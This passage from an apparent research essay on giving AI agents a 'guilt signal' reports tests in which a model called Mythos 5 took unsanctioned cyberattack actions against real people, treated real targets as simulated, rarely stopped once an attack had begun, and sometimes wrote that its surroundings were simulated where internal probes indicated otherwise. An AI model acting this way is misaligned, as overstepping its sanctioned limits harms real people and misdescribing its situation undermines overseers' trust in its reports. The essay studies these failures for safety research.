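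A model also seems harder to stop once it has begun an attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the institute again found reasoning in which the model treated real targets as simulated. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic replayed the incident with a warning about harm to real people added to the model's own notes. Before the attack had begun, the warning cut the chance that the model would start it from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence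 that it was dealing with real people raised this only to 5 per cent.

A guilt signal would therefore probably help more before an agent commits to a course of action than afterwards. In the earlier case, a reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but 40 per cent if the model took three more turns in between.

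None of these models had a guilt signal, however. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned rules, and the opposing reward was the same whether a model admitted to breaking a rule or explained the breach away. An agent whose guilt depended on its own judgment of whether it had broken a rule would have more reason to make excuses, because they could reduce the guilt.

If the signal came from the agent's internal activity instead, an excuse might not turn it off. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and applied it to 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. At 44 of those steps, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Even if the result is right, the signal would have been absent at the other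 190 steps.
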